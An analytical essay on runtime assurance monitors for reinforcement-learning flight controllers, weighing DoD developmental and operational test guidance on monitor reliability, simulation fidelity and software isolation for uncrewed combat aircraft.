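A safeguard that is good enough for a test campaign can be far too unreliable for a fleet. Suppose a monitor has to intervene once every ten flight hours and fails one time in 100. In 21 flights of two hours, it would have to intervene about four times, so the chance of an accident would be about 4 percent, and a safety pilot may still prevent it. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* cites plans for more than 1,000 uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's future companions for crewed fighters. If 1,000 such aircraft flew 200 hours a year with the same controller and monitor, the fleet would need 20,000 interventions and lose about 200 aircraft in the first year.

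The test campaign also has advantages that the fleet lacks. The team chooses the weather, plans the engagement, clears the airspace and ends the test when something looks odd. An operational aircraft will have no safety pilot, and its opponent will look for the conditions in which it performs worst.

Acceptance is also a broader judgment than permission. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on the developmental testing of autonomous systems gives the example of a system that commanders urgently want for a coming operation. The system has not been tested in some of the expected conditions and has already behaved in unintended ways several times, but using it immediately might save lives. The guidebook leaves open whether anyone can ethically employ it. A good monitor would remove some of the doubt about accidents in that case, but the doubt about whether the system would do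 its job would remain.

### What the 2025 guidebook credits to runtime assurance

The guidebook is advice for government test teams and explicitly not a directive. It describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" that surrounds the software being tested and can step in to bring the vehicle to a safe state. It covers the method under test execution, alongside instruments and interfaces for testers, and most of the benefits it lists concern testing:

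- Testers can explore more aggressively, because they have more confidence that the test is safe.
- They can try any algorithm that meets the interface requirements, however complex it is.
- After a problem, they can recover the vehicle quickly and continue the test.
- They can examine rare and extreme cases without added risk.

The second benefit comes close to the claim that safety holds whatever the controller learned. The guidebook applies it to algorithms that testers want to evaluate, and it fits what happened on the X-62A, where engineers replaced agents within minutes. The guidebook also states that runtime assurance data can help show compliance with safety standards and so support certification, but it does not name any evidence that a program could then leave out.

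The guidebook overstates the protection when it says that runtime assurance allows safe exploration "without the risk of catastrophic failures", which would be true only if the monitor and backup never failed. The word "deterministic" also fits badly with a later passage, which suggests that a monitor may use machine learning to recognize anomalies. A learned monitor may give the same answer every time it receives the same input, but engineers can't analyze it as they would a simple rule. The program would then have two components that are hard to verify, the monitor and the autonomy it checks.

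The department is more cautious about the method's drawbacks. According to the guidebook, it is "a significant challenge" to determine the multidimensional safety boundary and check it in real time. Monitoring takes computing power, complicates the design, and adds verification and validation requirements for the monitor itself. The guidebook also warns that the problem becomes harder when developers add safety monitors after initial development instead of integrating them from the start.

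That warning applies to a program that trains a controller first and expects a monitor to make it acceptable later, because the monitor may interrupt maneuvers the controller relies on. The guidebook also recommends that requirements define which responsibilities belong to the autonomy, to runtime assurance and to the fault management system. If nobody decides this early, two components may each rely on the other to handle a failed sensor.

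The same discussion criticizes a "fly-fix-fly" approach, in which developers fix safety failures only after they occur. The X-62A team also worked in quick cycles of flights and updates, but the trips and pilots were there to keep a failure in the agent from becoming an accident, so the team could learn from the agent's mistakes. That protection would not have justified learning about faults in the trip system the same way.

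### What the guidebook still asks of simulation

The guidebook recommends simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against using it as a replacement. It advises test teams to validate their models rigorously against data from physical tests and to update them as the system and its environment change. It also advises them to use standardized, accredited simulations and, where possible, to run the system's actual software inside them. The guidebook recommends government-owned simulations to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. A test team that follows this advice would not rely on the developer's training simulator as its main source of evidence.

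Another recommendation is that testers check whether simulation and flight agree in their variability as well as their averages. Variability matters a great deal for an envelope. In the floor example, suppose that simulated and real recoveries from a 100 m/s dive both use 217 m on average, but with a standard deviation of 5 m in the simulator and 15 m in the air. The simulator then predicts that about one recovery in 740 will need more than 232 m, when about one in six does in the air.

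The guidebook describes a "reality gap" that occurs when a simulation leaves out real-world uncertainties and interactions, and it notes that aligning virtual and physical testing is especially important for reinforcement learning. It also notes that testers like to run simulations faster than real time to cover many cases, but some decision software works properly only in real time. A thousand hours of simulated flight would then take a thousand hours on one computer, and speeding it up may change the behavior being tested.

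Two other methods in the guidebook could help a program justify a monitor. Automated boundary testing searches a simulation for places where the system's behavior changes quickly, and testers can then fly those cases. The results depend on the accuracy of the simulation, which the guidebook requires to be "sufficiently representative". Surrogate aircraft let a team test autonomy on a well-understood vehicle first, moving from a physics model to a small drone, then the X-62A, then the final aircraft. The guidebook cautions that differences between the surrogate and the final aircraft may limit what the results show. When the X-62A imitates an MQ-20, its flight data depend on a model of the MQ-20, so they can't show how a real MQ-20 would respond at the edge of its envelope.

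The guidebook's sections on runtime assurance, simulation and surrogates do not lower these expectations for a system that has a monitor. The sections are consistent without such an exception because runtime assurance mainly helps with what testers can safely try in the air, while the simulation advice concerns what they can conclude without flying.

### Lighter testing for isolated software

In its section on code isolation, the guidebook does let developers test changes to noncritical software more lightly if they keep it separate from safety-critical software, such as flight control. According to the guidebook, this will probably cover most software changes. Developers must use separate platforms and environments for each kind of software, and must still test changes to critical modules comprehensively.

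The Collaborative Combat Aircraft program divides the software in a similar way in its contracts. The companies that build the airframes supply the flight software, and the Air Force selected other companies to write the mission autonomy, the software that decides how to carry out a task. This lets the Air Force change the mission software without reopening the flight controls, but two companies have to agree on what each one's software guarantees.

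An advocate of runtime assurance could argue that a monitor on the flight-control side makes the mission autonomy noncritical, so lighter testing should be enough. This is fairly persuasive for the altitude floor. If the flight software rejects every command that would take the aircraft below its recoverable height, a change to the mission software can't cause a crash into the ground unless the flight software also fails. But the lighter testing is for software changes, and the section doesn't cover how accurate a training simulator has to be.

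The argument fails for hazards that the flight software can't check. Mission autonomy that selects targets is critical to the people on the ground, however well the developers isolate it from the control surfaces. A module's criticality therefore depends on the hazard. A program that labels the whole module critical or noncritical will either test the flight-path changes too much or the targeting changes too little.

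The department's guidance on assurance cases suggests that the argument would be better placed in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to its evidence. The guidebook advises developers to record possible "defeaters", meaning facts that would undermine a claim. The four premises behind runtime assurance fit this form well. Developers would record an optimistic bounding model, or a sensor that the network and monitor share, as a defeater of a specific claim, and a reviewer could ask what the program had done about it.

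### Operational testing and the exclusion of reinforcement learning

Developmental testing helps a program build a system, while operational testing shows whether the system works when its users operate it. The main rules for operational testing of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, with a focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, and the department plans to update it when test procedures for them mature.

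The December 2024 text therefore leaves out the method used to train many of the controllers that runtime assurance is supposed to protect. Other department rules still require operational testing of these controllers, but the manual gives no settled procedure for a program with, for example, a dogfighting agent trained by reinforcement learning. It also leaves open whether a monitor can stand in for evidence about the agent's training.

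For the systems it covers, the manual requires any simulation that complements live data in an evaluation to go through the usual verification, validation and accreditation under Instruction 5000.61 and the companion manual on simulation for operational testing. When an environment mixes live and simulated players, this work must focus on how faithfully the environment represents the system's performance and surroundings. The manual sets no lower requirement for systems with a monitor.

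The manual comes closest to runtime assurance when it instructs test organizations to support the monitoring of fielded systems. Its examples are automatic alert or disengage systems and the ability to return to earlier versions or "safer modes" if performance becomes a problem. A backup controller could count as a safer mode, but the manual treats these measures as something to support after fielding and gives no credit for them in the evaluation beforehand.

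The runtime assurance standard F3269 allows a function with no pedigree, but operational testers want to know much more about a model's origins. Under the manual, test organizations must work with the program manager to ensure that contracts give them access to the training and validation data, the trained models and the training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's performance results. Test organizations must also state when, how and how often the developers train the models, including any training during test events.

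The two documents have different purposes, and a program may have to satisfy both. A designer uses F3269 to show that the aircraft stays within its bounds. An operational tester has to judge whether the system is effective and suitable in combat, as well as safe, and a monitor can't provide evidence of effectiveness. A contractor that kept no record of its training simulator, believing the monitor made the simulator irrelevant, might satisfy the safety standard but have little evidence to offer an operational tester.

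The manual also bars testers from using training data to evaluate operational performance. They must hold back an independent test set that the developers never see and that includes conditions absent from training. The same principle, applied to reinforcement learning, would bar a program from using its training simulator, unchanged, as the independent test. An agent that has learned to exploit an error in the simulated wing will exploit it again in every evaluation that uses the same wing. The department has not yet written this rule for reinforcement learning, but a tester who accepted its reasoning would ask for a second, separately validated simulator, even if the aircraft carried an excellent monitor.
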